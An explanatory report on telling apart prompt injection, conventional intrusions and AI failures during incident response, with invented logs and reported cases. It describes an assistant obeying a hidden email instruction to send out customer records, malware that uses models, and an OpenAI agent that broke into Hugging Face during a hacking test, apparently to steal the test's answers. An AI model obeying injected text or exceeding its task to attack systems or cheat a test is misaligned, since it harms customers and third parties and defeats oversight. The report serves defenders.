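A hotel-booking company has an AI assistant that answers suppliers' emails overnight. The mail gateway raises an alert because the assistant's account has sent a large file to a new address. The analyst collects the lines below. These lines and those in the next two cases are invented.

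```
18:22:40  mail      received id=5310 from=outside subject="Updated room rates"
02:09:38  identity  account=svc-booking-ai login=valid source=app-server-2
02:09:41  app       trace=7f3a read_email id=5310
02:09:52  app       trace=7f3a call=c8 export_customers rows=11240
02:10:03  app       trace=7f3a call=c9 send_email to=records@northquay.example
02:10:04  mail      sent account=svc-booking-ai to=records@northquay.example
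```

The valid login means very little, since a thief with the assistant's credentials would also log in successfully. The source is slightly better evidence, because the assistant always runs on that server, and a thief would need to be on it too or send commands through it.

The mail server recorded the message one second after call c9, with the same recipient, so the message clearly came from the model. The analyst then opens email 5310 and finds, below the room rates, an instruction for the assistant to send all customer records to the Northquay address for an audit. That address appears nowhere else in the context. The identity and endpoint records for the past month contain nothing unusual, and the company last edited the system prompt five weeks ago.

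This is an attack on an AI system, as far as anyone can tell in an hour. Small changes to the records would have led to a different answer:

| If the records had shown this instead | The provisional class would be |
|---|---|
| A sent message with no matching trace, and a login from an unfamiliar address | Conventional intrusion |
| The instruction in an internal document, which an employee's account edited from a new device at 23:50 | Both |
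| No hostile text, and a recipient whose name resembles that of the right supplier | AI failure without an attacker |
| Calls c8 and c9, but no stored copy of what the model read | Undecided |

The situation in the last row is probably common. Saul writes that AWS's customers often lack logs of prompts and answers when an incident begins. Without those logs, the analyst knows that the assistant sent the file but not why. Email 5310 may still be in the inbox, and reading it takes a minute. If the sender has recalled or deleted it, the mail provider may have a copy.

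### An AI bill twenty times the usual

A retailer's website has a shopping agent that runs on a rented model. On Tuesday evening the finance system raises an alert because the day's bill is twenty times Monday's. The cause could be a stolen key, model extraction, a runaway loop or many new customers.

A bill like this is the number of requests times the average amount of text processed per request times the average price per unit of text. Checking each factor separately is quicker than reading prompts.

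| Explanation | What the usage records would probably show | Provisional class |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Calls with no trace in the company's own application, perhaps from new addresses or for models it never uses | Conventional intrusion |
| Model extraction | Requests through the normal application from a few accounts, with systematic small variations | Attack on an AI system |
| Runaway loop | Normal numbers of users and requests, but a few requests with thousands of model calls each | AI failure without an attacker, unless hostile text started the loop |
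| Ordinary growth | Many more users, each with about the usual amount of text | No incident |

People buy stolen keys, so the thief may have no interest in the retailer or its data. AWS's hypothetical case suggests other signs to check for. A user who lists the available models, requests access to new ones and removes the guardrails may intend to use the company's account for their own purposes. A log entry showing that someone deleted the logging settings would be even more alarming, because an ordinary surge in customers gives nobody a reason to delete them.

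In this case, the analyst finds the following.

```
Mon  key=shop-agent traces=10000 calls=30000  tokens=60M   sources=usual
Tue  key=shop-agent traces=10012 calls=144000 tokens=1200M sources=usual
Tue  12 longest traces           calls=114000 tokens=1140M
     last tool result in each: "stock check incomplete, please repeat"
```

The number of requests hardly rose, so growth in use doesn't explain the alert. Twelve requests account for 95% of the day's tokens. In each, the agent checked the stock, received a message asking it to repeat the check, and did so about 9,500 times. A stolen key is unlikely because every call belongs to a trace in the retailer's own application. Model extraction is also unlikely, because 12 requests stuck in a loop would reveal little about the model.

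The analyst still has to find out who wrote that message. OWASP notes that runaway resource use can occur without malicious intent or when a prompt injection causes an endless loop. Here the text comes from the retailer's own stock system, and the change log shows that a developer reworded its error messages on Monday night, so this is a failure without an attacker. If the same words had come from a seller's product page, the analyst would have to consider whether the seller put them there on purpose.

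### Encrypted files on a server that hosts a model

An engineering firm runs a language model on its own server, gpu-03. Staff arrive and can't open any files on it. One alert reports mass encryption. Another reports that the model's hash no longer matches, which OWASP's table lists as a sign of AI compromise.

```
01:37:12  vpn       user=admin2 login=valid source=198.51.100.44 first_seen=yes
01:52:30  endpoint  host=gpu-03 new process "upd" started_by=remote_login:admin2
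02:05:10  endpoint  host=gpu-03 "upd" began rewriting files
02:11:02  endpoint  host=gpu-03 "upd" finished, files=48211
02:11:44  storage   host=gpu-03 model weights: hash mismatch
06:00:00  app       host=gpu-03 model requests since midnight=0
```

The hash changed because the ransomware had encrypted the weights along with everything else. The model received no requests that night, so it can't have been used in the attack, and someone logged in as an administrator from a new address before the damage. This is a conventional intrusion, even though it damaged the model.

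A remote login started the process "upd". If the model's own application had started it, that conclusion could be wrong, because an agent that can run commands might have followed an instruction to download and start the program. The responder would then have to check what input the model had received. Encrypted files are a good reason to start with the conventional explanation, but looking up what started the process takes only a moment.

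The intruder also had about half an hour on the network before the encryption began, and perhaps more on earlier visits. That was long enough to copy the weights or edit documents the model retrieves. The firm shouldn't assume the AI system will be sound once the files are restored. It needs to check the restored weights against a hash stored somewhere the intruder couldn't reach, and check the document store for recent edits. Either check could change the classification to "both".

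### Two ways to get it wrong

The first mistake is to treat a prompt injection as a stolen account, which is easy to do because the records show a real account doing something its owner never intended. Habit may also contribute, as Meghnagi and colleagues observe that organisations have playbooks, or prepared procedures, for ransomware and account takeover but few for prompt injection.

Suppose the hotel-booking company had made this mistake and had changed the assistant's password, cancelled its old login tokens and restarted it. The assistant would have logged in with the new password, read email 5310 or another like it, and sent the list again. A repeat like this is the clearest sign of the error, because the same kind of act happens from the usual server, during the same sort of work, under a credential that nobody has had time to steal.

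The incident may take a while to recur, because a model doesn't follow an injected instruction every time it reads it. If this assistant followed the instruction on 30% of readings, independently each time, there would be a 49% chance of no recurrence in the next two readings. That chance would fall below 5% only after nine readings. A weekend without incident after a password change is therefore poor evidence that the password was the problem.

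The opposite mistake is to treat a break-in as a fault in the model. A team that has seen its assistant make odd mistakes before may assume this is another one, rewrite the system prompt, go back to an earlier version of the model and close the ticket. None of this removes an intruder who has the assistant's credentials or access to its server.

This error can stay hidden for longer, because the intruder may leave the assistant alone from then on. Signs are likely to appear elsewhere, such as a new administrator account, a login to another system or a guardrail that someone has removed again. The team can check whether the model is sending the messages by switching the assistant off. If its account keeps sending them, they can't be coming from the model. If they stop, the result is less conclusive, because an intruder may have noticed the change or been working through the assistant.

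Overlooking an intruder is usually more dangerous than overlooking an injection. An injection can repeat the same harm, within the limits of what the assistant can do, whereas an intruder can get new passwords, reach more machines and eventually do things that have nothing to do with the AI system.

### When to investigate both at once

A team can investigate an attack on the AI system and a conventional intrusion at the same time. One responder can review the traces and the text the model read while another checks logins, processes and file changes. They should share times, account names, outside addresses and document identifiers as soon as they find them. For example, an address in a hostile email may also appear in the firewall's records, and neither responder would see the connection alone.

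Microsoft recommends putting one person in command, not necessarily the top technical expert. Having one commander matters more when there are two lines of inquiry, because each responder sees only half of the evidence and may become attached to the explanation that half suggests.

Running both investigations makes sense in at least four situations:

- The records can't show whether the model produced the harmful act.
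- The model did produce it, but an unusual login or process came first.
- An injection exposed a password or key, or made the system run code. An attacker could have used the API key from MathGPT, for instance, without going through the model.
- An intruder could write to anything the model reads, including its system prompt, documents and memory.

A second analyst's check usually costs little compared with the loss it could prevent. Suppose an hour of the analyst's time costs 100 dollars, an unnoticed intruder would cost the company 500,000 dollars, and an hour's check would find half of such intruders. The check is worthwhile whenever the chance of an intrusion is above 0.04%. These figures are invented, but they could be wrong by a factor of ten and still favour checking in most of the cases on the list. The argument is weaker for a small company at night, when there may be no second analyst.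 The person on call should then do quick checks for both kinds of incident, such as matching the act to a tool call and looking at recent logins, before investigating either in depth.

The team can reasonably stop the second investigation, the search for an intruder, once it has matched every harmful act to a tool call, can explain the text that prompted each call, and has accounted for all logins to the relevant accounts and servers in the period under review. If the logs cover only two weeks, the team cannot say anything about earlier logins and should record that in the ticket.

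### What evidence supports such schemes

The closest thing to a trial is a study by Tuscano and Disso, published in the *Journal of Cybersecurity and Privacy* in January 2026. They propose GenAI-IRF, a response framework for generative AI with a playbook and six archetypes, or recurrent types of incident. It is meant to cover problems such as model manipulation, data theft, cascades of misinformation and prompts that gain someone extra privileges. They evaluated the framework through simulated scenarios and reviews by AI security practitioners from universities, finance and technology companies.

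The study reports strong agreement between raters, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two raters sorted cases into six equally common types, they would agree by chance one time in six, and a kappa of 0.88 would mean they chose the same type about 90% of the time.

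That is a good result for consistency, but it doesn't show that the raters were right, since two responders could agree perfectly while both wrongly blaming a stolen password for an injection. Kumakaw and OWASP also classify prompt injection differently, so raters who had learned one scheme could agree with each other almost every time and still disagree with raters who had learned the other.

Simulations also tend to be easier than real incidents. A written scenario has to include what happened, or at least the clues, whereas someone responding to a real incident may find that nobody kept the prompts. Tuscano and Disso also report a score of 86.4 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale questionnaire, which means that people found the framework easy to use. They report faster resolution than with baseline procedures, too. That is encouraging, but a result from controlled scenarios may not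 hold for an incident that starts with a vague complaint from the finance department.

OWASP and AWS offer less evidence. A panel of experts produced OWASP's guide, and its criteria for each layer don't give figures for how often each sign appears in either kind of incident. AWS demonstrates its method on one invented case and doesn't report any trial of it.

No published study appears to measure how accurately responders tell attacks on AI systems from conventional intrusions and from failures without an attacker. Researchers do measure accuracy on conventional alerts, so the gap isn't due to a lack of methods. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an assistant that suggests which background information an analyst should check when investigating an intrusion alert. In an experiment with 13 non-experts, the assistant raised classification accuracy by 21.1% and cut the time per alert by 24%.

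*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent on 794 cases, including password guessing, unauthorised access and misconfiguration. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. The study cites operational data suggesting that experienced analysts who are short of time and information typically recognise 85% to 90% of real attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. The analysts didn't work through the same 794 cases, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, if experienced analysts miss at least one conventional attack in ten, they probably won't do better on incidents they have seldom seen.

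Measuring this for AI incidents requires cases with a known answer, which real incidents often lack. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working security operations centre. On seven tickets, the assistant judged the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one of these was a clear error by the assistant. A computer had contacted a legitimate service that shows visitors their own internet address. Some malware also contacts such services, and the alert included the hash of one such program as background. The assistant looked up the hash as if it were related to that computer. The other six disagreements were judgement calls.

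Staged incidents would avoid this problem, because the person who stages them knows the cause. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for exercises that simulate AI-specific attacks, empirical testing, and playbooks validated in operation. A useful study would mix staged injections, break-ins, failures and combinations of them, remove some of the logs, and give each responder an hour per case. It would also need to be fairly large. If responders classified 80 of 100 cases correctly, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. With only 25 cases of each kind, the margin for any one kind would be about 16 points, so the study could detect only a large difference between how well responders recognise injections and how well they recognise break-ins.

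## Incidents that look like one kind and are the other

Investigators have reconstructed several incidents in enough detail to show how a hasty label would have been wrong. Most were conventional intrusions in which an AI service appeared in the records. EchoLeak was the opposite, an attack on an AI assistant that could have been mistaken for office traffic.

### Commands kept in an OpenAI account

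In July 2025, Microsoft's incident response team investigated an organisation where intruders had been present for several months. The team found web shells, which are scripts on a server that run an attacker's commands. The intruders had tampered with Visual Studio utilities, which are programs for software developers, and malicious processes inside these utilities passed commands to the web shells. The team then searched for other Visual Studio utilities that loaded unusual libraries, which led it to the program that Microsoft (2025) named SesameOp.

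SesameOp is a backdoor in the older sense of the word, a program that gives an intruder continued access to a computer. It received its commands through the OpenAI Assistants API, a service for building custom assistants that OpenAI planned to retire in August 2026. The exchange worked like this:

1. The malware connected to an OpenAI account with a key stored in its own code and registered the infected computer's name there.
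2. It read the account's list of assistants. Each had a description field, which the attackers used as a signal. "SLEEP" told the malware to wait, and "Payload" meant that a command was ready.
3. It fetched the command, deleted the message from the account, then decrypted the command and ran it on the computer.
4. It posted the encrypted output as a new message and created an assistant marked "Result" to tell the attackers that the output was ready.

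OpenAI's review found that the account had made only limited API calls and had not used any models. The attackers had used the service to leave and collect messages, so this was a conventional intrusion, and AI did not operate it.

An analyst who saw only the network traffic could easily have got this wrong, because a developer's computer that contacts OpenAI every day looks like one with a coding assistant. If the analyst did connect the traffic with the break-in, they might be tempted to call it an "AI attack", and the team might start looking for a malicious prompt that didn't exist.

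Evidence on the host showed which kind of incident this was. A Visual Studio utility with a doctored configuration file beside it had loaded a library called Netapi64.dll, which left a marker file in the Windows temporary folder. Microsoft also published a search that groups connections to OpenAI's API by the program that made them. The results below are invented and cover 30 days.

| Program | Devices | Days with connections | Connections |
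|---|---|---|---|
| Code editor | 140 | 22 | 61,000 |
| The company's own sales assistant | 2 | 30 | 900,000 |
| Visual Studio utility | 1 | 30 | 4,300 |

The third row has the fewest connections, but it is the one to investigate because a small developer utility has no obvious reason to contact OpenAI every day, including weekends. The traffic could still come from a colleague's experiment, so the next step is to check which libraries the utility loads. The search would have missed the intruders' library if they had put it into the code editor, because its connections would have been lost among the other 61,000.

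### Malware that queries a model while it runs

Some malware uses a language model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL posed as an image generator. While the user typed descriptions of pictures, it prompted Qwen2.5-Coder, a model available through Hugging Face, to write Windows commands that would gather system information and copy office documents into one folder. It ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers' server. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

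PROMPTSTEAL and SesameOp could look much the same to a network monitor because both contact a legitimate AI service over an encrypted connection. But PROMPTSTEAL used a model to write commands that a human attacker would otherwise have written, so the incident was AI-operated as well as a conventional intrusion. Neither program attacked an AI system belonging to the victim.

Google has described three other programs of this type. PROMPTFLUX appears in the 2025 report, HONESTCUE in the February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, and PROMPTSPY, which the security firm ESET discovered, in the May 2026 edition.

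| Malware | What the model does | Traces on the device | Status when Google reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect documents | A folder of copied documents; an upload to an unfamiliar server | In use against Ukraine |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code | A new script in the Startup folder; copies on removable drives; a log of the model's answers | Experimental, unable to break into a device |
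| HONESTCUE | Writes code that downloads further malware | A process that compiles and runs new code in memory, then downloads a program | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Chooses where to tap on an Android phone's screen | An app that reads the screen through accessibility functions; an "Uninstall" button that doesn't respond | Absent from Google Play, as far as Google could detect |

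One version of PROMPTFLUX prompts the model to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour, so a file hash would be out of date by the time another company received it. The malware copies itself to the Startup folder no matter how the code changes. HONESTCUE is harder to find afterwards because the code the model writes for it never reaches the disk, so endpoint detection has to catch it as it runs.

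The AI provider may not recognise such malware from its prompts. HONESTCUE's prompt is for a short program that downloads and runs a file, and Google thinks it unlikely that anyone would call the prompt malicious without knowing where it came from. The API key inside the malware is more useful to the provider, which can disable the key and look up what else it was used for. PROMPTSPY's operators, however, can send the malware a new key at any time.

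### Stolen keys and copied models

The security firm Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in 2024 for using stolen credentials to run language models at the owner's expense. In the case that prompted the term, intruders used stolen cloud credentials to reach hosted models, and Sysdig estimated that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. The first symptom is usually odd model use or a large bill, like the retailer's in the previous section, but the cause is ordinary credential theft.

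Thieves often steal AI keys to resell them. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a black market supplied partly by attackers who exploit weaknesses, such as default passwords, in open-source tools that store people's AI keys. In its May report, the group also describes software that combines many accounts behind a single address, which hides who is sending what.

One stolen key may carry prompts from many people who don't know each other. A responder who reads those prompts first might find role-play, requests for malware and homework questions, and conclude that users are attacking the company's chatbot. The responder could catch this mistake by checking the usage records, because the calls would have no trace in the chatbot's own application.

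Heavy use can also hide an attack on the model itself. Google found a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The senders needed no stolen password, and in billing records they might have looked like ordinary high-volume customers.

Google identified the campaign by considering the prompts together. One instruction told Gemini to keep its "thinking content" in the user's language, and the questions covered so many kinds of task that Google inferred an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time, but doesn't say how many similar campaigns they missed.

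### Malware that borrows the victim's coding assistant

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software. When a developer installed one, a script collected passwords and access tokens and published them in a new repository under the developer's own GitHub account. The script also looked for AI coding assistants on the computer and ran any it found with a prompt to search for files that might contain secrets.

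Google Threat Intelligence Group describes QUIETVAULT, a program that steals GitHub and npm tokens (npm is the main public store of JavaScript packages), runs the victim's own AI tools to find more secrets, and publishes what it finds on GitHub.

Someone who reads only the assistant's log will see it search private folders for keys, as it might after a successful prompt injection. The process records show what started the assistant. If an installation script launched it and supplied the prompt, no hostile web page or email was needed. Elastic, a security software vendor, has one rule that fires when a coding assistant starts with its permission checks switched off, and another for AI tools that read sensitive files. Developers who routinely switch the checks off to save time would also set off the first rule.

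By the definitions used here, the Nx malware was also an attack on an AI system, because it gave the assistant input that made it help leak data. The assistant did some of the attackers' searching, so the AI-operated label fits too. But the conventional part came first, and the script would still have stolen the tokens on a computer with no assistant installed.

A similar confusion can arise when the compromised software is an AI product. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised several software projects, including LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to models from different providers. The group planted a program that stole cloud keys and GitHub tokens, and profited from them through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups. The same campaign hit Trivy, a scanner for software flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes the method as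 traditional supply-chain tactics, and the attackers did not need to manipulate a model. However, the stolen keys could have included some for AI services, in which case a victim might first have noticed the break-in through unexpected charges for AI use.

Employees can also give a misleading first report in good faith. Someone who tells the help desk, "ChatGPT told me to run this command, and now the laptop is acting strangely," may have followed an attacker's instructions, even though the report sounds like a model's mistake or an injection. Google describes a campaign, first seen in December 2025, in which attackers got chatbots to write realistic instructions for fixing a common computer problem, with a malicious command as the solution. The attackers used the chatbots' sharing function to make the conversations public, then bought advertisements that linked to them. Victims who pasted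 the command into their computers installed malware.

The conversation was real, but the victim had not taken part in it. A responder can check the employee's chat history for the conversation and the browser history for a shared link opened from an advertisement. If only the link is there, the company is dealing with malware and a deceived employee, and its own chatbot account is probably not compromised.

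### Anthropic's espionage case

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. It estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

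The agent relied mostly on ordinary security tools, so a victim would have seen scans, tests for known flaws and logins with stolen passwords. "Conventional intrusion" would have been a correct but incomplete label. Anthropic could also see the model's part in the attack because the prompts and answers passed through its service. Some answers included claims to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

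Almost all the evidence for how much of the work the AI did comes from Anthropic, which published no indicators of compromise that other organisations could search for. Elastic lists the case and the Hugging Face intrusion as examples of AI driving conventional techniques.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the model-sharing site's production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials.

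The intrusion began with a malicious dataset on an AI platform. The dataset exploited flaws in the software that processes uploads, much as a malicious model file does. This could be mistaken for poisoning, but no model had to read the dataset. Elastic's summary of the attack includes the ATLAS label for a compromise of the AI supply chain through data. Even though that label is correct, it could lead an analyst to treat the attack as the wrong kind of incident.

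Hugging Face's first account described two ways of running code through the dataset software. Its technical timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), gave more detail. According to Elastic's summary, one method made a worker, the program that processes datasets, return files from its own computer, including secrets and source code. The other made the worker run the agent's code. The agent had first tried to obtain cloud credentials by sending the worker to an outside address, but a list of permitted addresses blocked the attempt.

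From the worker, the agent gained control of the underlying machine and collected cloud and cluster credentials. It used these to move into several internal clusters, which are groups of servers that run software together. It exchanged commands and data through ordinary public web services, switching services as it went. HiddenLayer (2026), a security company, found two public repositories where the agent had left material to be collected later.

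Hugging Face recovered 17,613 of the agent's actions between 9 and 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters of related actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day. The last column divides that number by the minutes in the day, counting 9 July only from the first recorded action and 13 July only up to the last.

| Day | Main activity | Actions | Actions per minute |
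|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | First access and command channel | 3,779 | 2.9 |
| Friday 10 July | Exploring | 1,135 | 0.8 |
| Saturday 11 July | Moving through clusters and networks | 7,677 | 5.3 |
| Sunday 12 July | Internal network and source code | 3,892 | 2.7 |
| Monday 13 July | Taking data, keeping access, removing traces | 1,130 | 1.3 |

About two-thirds of the activity fell on the weekend, and some of it took place outside Hugging Face. The agent spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face, according to the summary in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

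Most of the actions failed. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, as saying that every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud service was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. Carreira's impression was that the agent was finding out what it could do and wasn't trying to break things. Elastic reports that the only customer content the agent accessed was in five datasets with solutions to security tests.

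This reconstruction is unusually complete because Hugging Face obtained the agent's logs from a code sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) that the agent had used. Most victims have only their own records. The total still covers only the actions investigators could recover.

### How Hugging Face noticed and read the attack

Hugging Face already used a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals in that system flagged the break-in. In its disclosure, Hugging Face doesn't say which signals, when the first one appeared or how many false alarms the system normally raises. It later changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the alert about this break-in took longer.

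The team then had to make sense of a log of more than 17,000 events, which would take one person about 147 hours to read at 30 seconds per event. Hugging Face had AI agents go through it instead. The agents rebuilt the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. It doesn't report how often the agents were wrong.

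Hugging Face first tried to do the analysis with leading commercial models that run on their providers' servers. This meant sending the models large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face, they can't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

The team switched to GLM 5.2, a model from Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside Hugging Face. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. It says it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

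Another option is to apply for special access in advance. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable models for security work to approved users. Approval might prevent some refusals, but the logs would still leave the company. A small organisation may prefer this to buying the hardware to run a large model, provided it first removes live passwords and keys from the logs.

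Responders can also misread a model's refusal as a sign that someone planted text to stop the analysis. At Hugging Face, real attack commands were enough to trigger the guardrails.

### How OpenAI recognised its own models

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it knew that an agent had carried it out but not which model the agent used or who was running it. The company thought the model might be a hosted one with its safety rules bypassed, or an open-weight one without restrictions.

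Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, summarises OpenAI's account of what happened next. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July, still unaware that its own models were responsible. On 20 July, after an internal investigation found Hugging Face credentials, OpenAI asked Hugging Face for help revoking them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. OpenAI then realised that the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

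The matching credentials connected the two sides, which neither company could have done from its own logs alone. OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to steal the test's answers, and it describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat in the post quoted by Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

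The attribution has support beyond OpenAI's own account. Three researchers from METR (2026) and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later worked at OpenAI's offices and examined how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. They took no payment but relied on OpenAI for the transcripts.

Hugging Face had therefore suffered a conventional intrusion carried out by an AI. For OpenAI, the same incident was an AI failure without an attacker, because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. A responder at Hugging Face could not have known that on 16 July and had to deal with the break-in either way.

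### Familiar steps at an unfamiliar scale

Someone who had never investigated an AI system would recognise most of what the agent did at Hugging Face. Elastic compared the published account with its existing detection rules and found rules for several stages.

| Stage | What the agent did | What existing rules look for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Made a dataset worker run its code | A worker or web service that starts a command shell or a download program |
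| Collecting credentials | Read secrets and access tokens on the worker | Searches for passwords in settings; reads of token files |
| Using credentials | Checked its permissions, read cluster secrets, moved to other clusters | Rapid reads of many secrets; a cloud identity used from a new place |
| Command channel | Sent encoded data through changing public services | Encoding of data just before a connection to an unusual domain |

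Elastic sells these rules and doesn't claim they cover everything the agent tried. Its replay of the attack used public information and made-up data, so it can't show how early the rules would have fired on Hugging Face's real systems or how many harmless events would also have triggered them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* nevertheless reaches a similar view, that the operator made familiar moves with new speed and autonomy.

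The rules in the table detect the results of an action, so they work whether a person, a script or a model caused it. For example, a dataset worker that opens a command shell deserves attention in all three cases. A list of bad domains would have helped less, because the agent kept moving between public services that many companies have good reasons to allow.

Scale still matters to incident responders. Hugging Face told Fortune that agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster, and leave defenders with far more evidence to interpret. An attacker whose agents try thousands of things can also get in through a weakness that a person would find too tedious to look for.

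### What marks an AI operator

Hugging Face's responders noticed behaviour that seemed more like an automated loop than a careful person, and Elastic collected their observations. The table also lists pace, volume and short-lived infrastructure, and gives an ordinary explanation for each sign.

| Sign | At Hugging Face | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 5.3 actions a minute on the busiest day | Any script or scanner, many of which are much faster |
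| Volume | About 17,600 actions in four and a half days | A script, or several people working in shifts |
| Repeating a step that had already worked | The same command again within seconds | A script that retries; two intruders who don't coordinate |
| A skilled move, then a malformed command | Sound techniques followed by pointless commands | A beginner using an expert's tool |
| Incoherent input | Large amounts of invented or meaningless text | A testing tool that sends random data |
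| Careless secrecy | Encryption keys left behind | A careless person |
| Disposable infrastructure | Many short-lived sandboxes, changing public services | Common practice among human attackers |
| Traces of a task | Searches that named a security test | A person who wants the answers, or a false trail |

The pace is less impressive than the total, averaging one action every 11 seconds even on the busiest day. That is slow for a script and not much faster than a small team of people could work. But a simple script would struggle to read the result of each attempt and choose a sensible next one, thousands of times over four days. To see this adaptation, an analyst has to follow the sequence of commands, which takes longer than counting them.

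Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of intrusions have an AI operator, and that repeated commands appear in 60% of those and 20% of the rest. Seeing repeated commands then raises the chance of an AI operator from 5% to about 14%. Three independent signs of the same strength would raise it to about 59%. But one badly written script can produce pace, volume and repetition together, so seeing all three may be only slightly stronger evidence than seeing one.

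The last sign in the table was the most specific one at Hugging Face, since few scripts would search for the name of a security test. It was informative because this agent had an unusual goal. An agent sent to steal customer records would search for them, as a human thief would.

Analysts also have to distinguish a tool that a model wrote from an intrusion that a model conducted. Google Threat Intelligence Group is highly confident that criminals used AI to help find and exploit a software flaw, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It also describes malware called LONGSTREAM that checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, apparently because a model generated the checks as harmless-looking filler. Code like this shows that a model did some of the preparation, but a person may still have typed every command during the break-in.

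Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* reports that Sysdig saw an "AI-agent-led" intrusion in May 2026. The attacker got in through a flaw in Marimo, a data analysis tool, used 11 network addresses to connect with stolen cloud credentials, and reached a database in under an hour. The speed and changing addresses alone wouldn't justify calling the intrusion AI-led, since a person with prepared scripts could manage both.

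A victim can often say that an AI operator is likely, but the company that runs the model can prove it much more easily. Anthropic had the prompts in the GTG-1002 case, and OpenAI had its models' transcripts. Hugging Face had thousands of the agent's commands and still could not name the model. A responder who suspects an AI operator should record the signs with exact times and keep any API keys, account names and outside addresses, which a provider can look up in its own records.

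## Confirming the cause when the system does not repeat itself

In the hotel-booking case, the analyst concluded within an hour that hidden text in email 5310 had probably made the assistant send out 11,240 customer records. The logs can't show that the assistant would have behaved properly without that text, so the team has to test whether it would have.

With ordinary software, responders can often confirm the cause by repeating the input. As Microsoft describes it, the same input produces the same bad output, so responders trace the code path, fix the defect and check that the output has changed. But a language model may answer differently when given the same prompt again. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation, but a hosted model's output may still vary slightly because rounding errors can depend on which other requests the server is processing.

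The model may also have changed. A provider can point a general model name at a newer release, adjust the filters around the model or retire the version that processed the email, sometimes without telling customers. If the team reruns the request a month later and nothing happens, the email may have been harmless, the same model may not have followed the instruction this time, or a different model may have processed it.

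An investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without finding a single defect, because there may not be one. Microsoft notes that harmful behaviour can emerge from a combination of training data, fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose), the user's request and retrieved documents.

### Reconstruction and replay

Reconstruction means establishing from the logs what happened. Replay means rerunning a recorded request, unchanged or with one part altered, to find out what caused the output. Meghnagi and colleagues call reconstruction "replay" and advise investigators to rely mainly on the logs. Rerunning a request many times can provide good evidence of the cause, although a single rerun is poor evidence.

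*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), which examines forensic reconstruction from agents' logs, shows that a tool log can establish what the agent submitted and what it received back. In the hotel case, the tool log recorded the Northquay address, which appeared in the stored context only in email 5310.

If the address had also appeared in a supplier directory the assistant had retrieved, the logs would no longer show which copy the model had used. An investigator who named the email as the source might be right, but the records wouldn't support the finding. The paper therefore counts a justified "cannot tell" separately from an unsupported assertion. It also recommends keeping each record's content with its identifiers, since an investigator needs both to check which source the model used.

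### What to copy first

Both jobs depend on evidence that responders can easily destroy while stopping the harm. The table gives a sensible order for copying that evidence.

| Order | What to copy | What can destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The context and raw outputs of the affected requests | Purging conversation history; a short retention period |
| 2 | The system prompt, tool definitions and guardrail settings | Editing the prompt to block the attack |
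| 3 | The document store and its search index | Deleting the suspect document; rebuilding the index |
| 4 | The agent's memory | Resetting memory; letting the agent run on and overwrite entries |
| 5 | The exact model version, or the weights if the company has them | Retraining; replacing the model without keeping the old one |
| 6 | Tool-side logs, such as those of the mail server and databases | Rebuilding a server; deleting the assistant's account with its mailbox; routine log deletion |

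Investigators save the context first because it is often the hardest item to recreate, while a mail server may keep its logs for weeks. An item lower on the list should move to the top if someone is about to destroy it, for example if a colleague is about to reset the system's memory.

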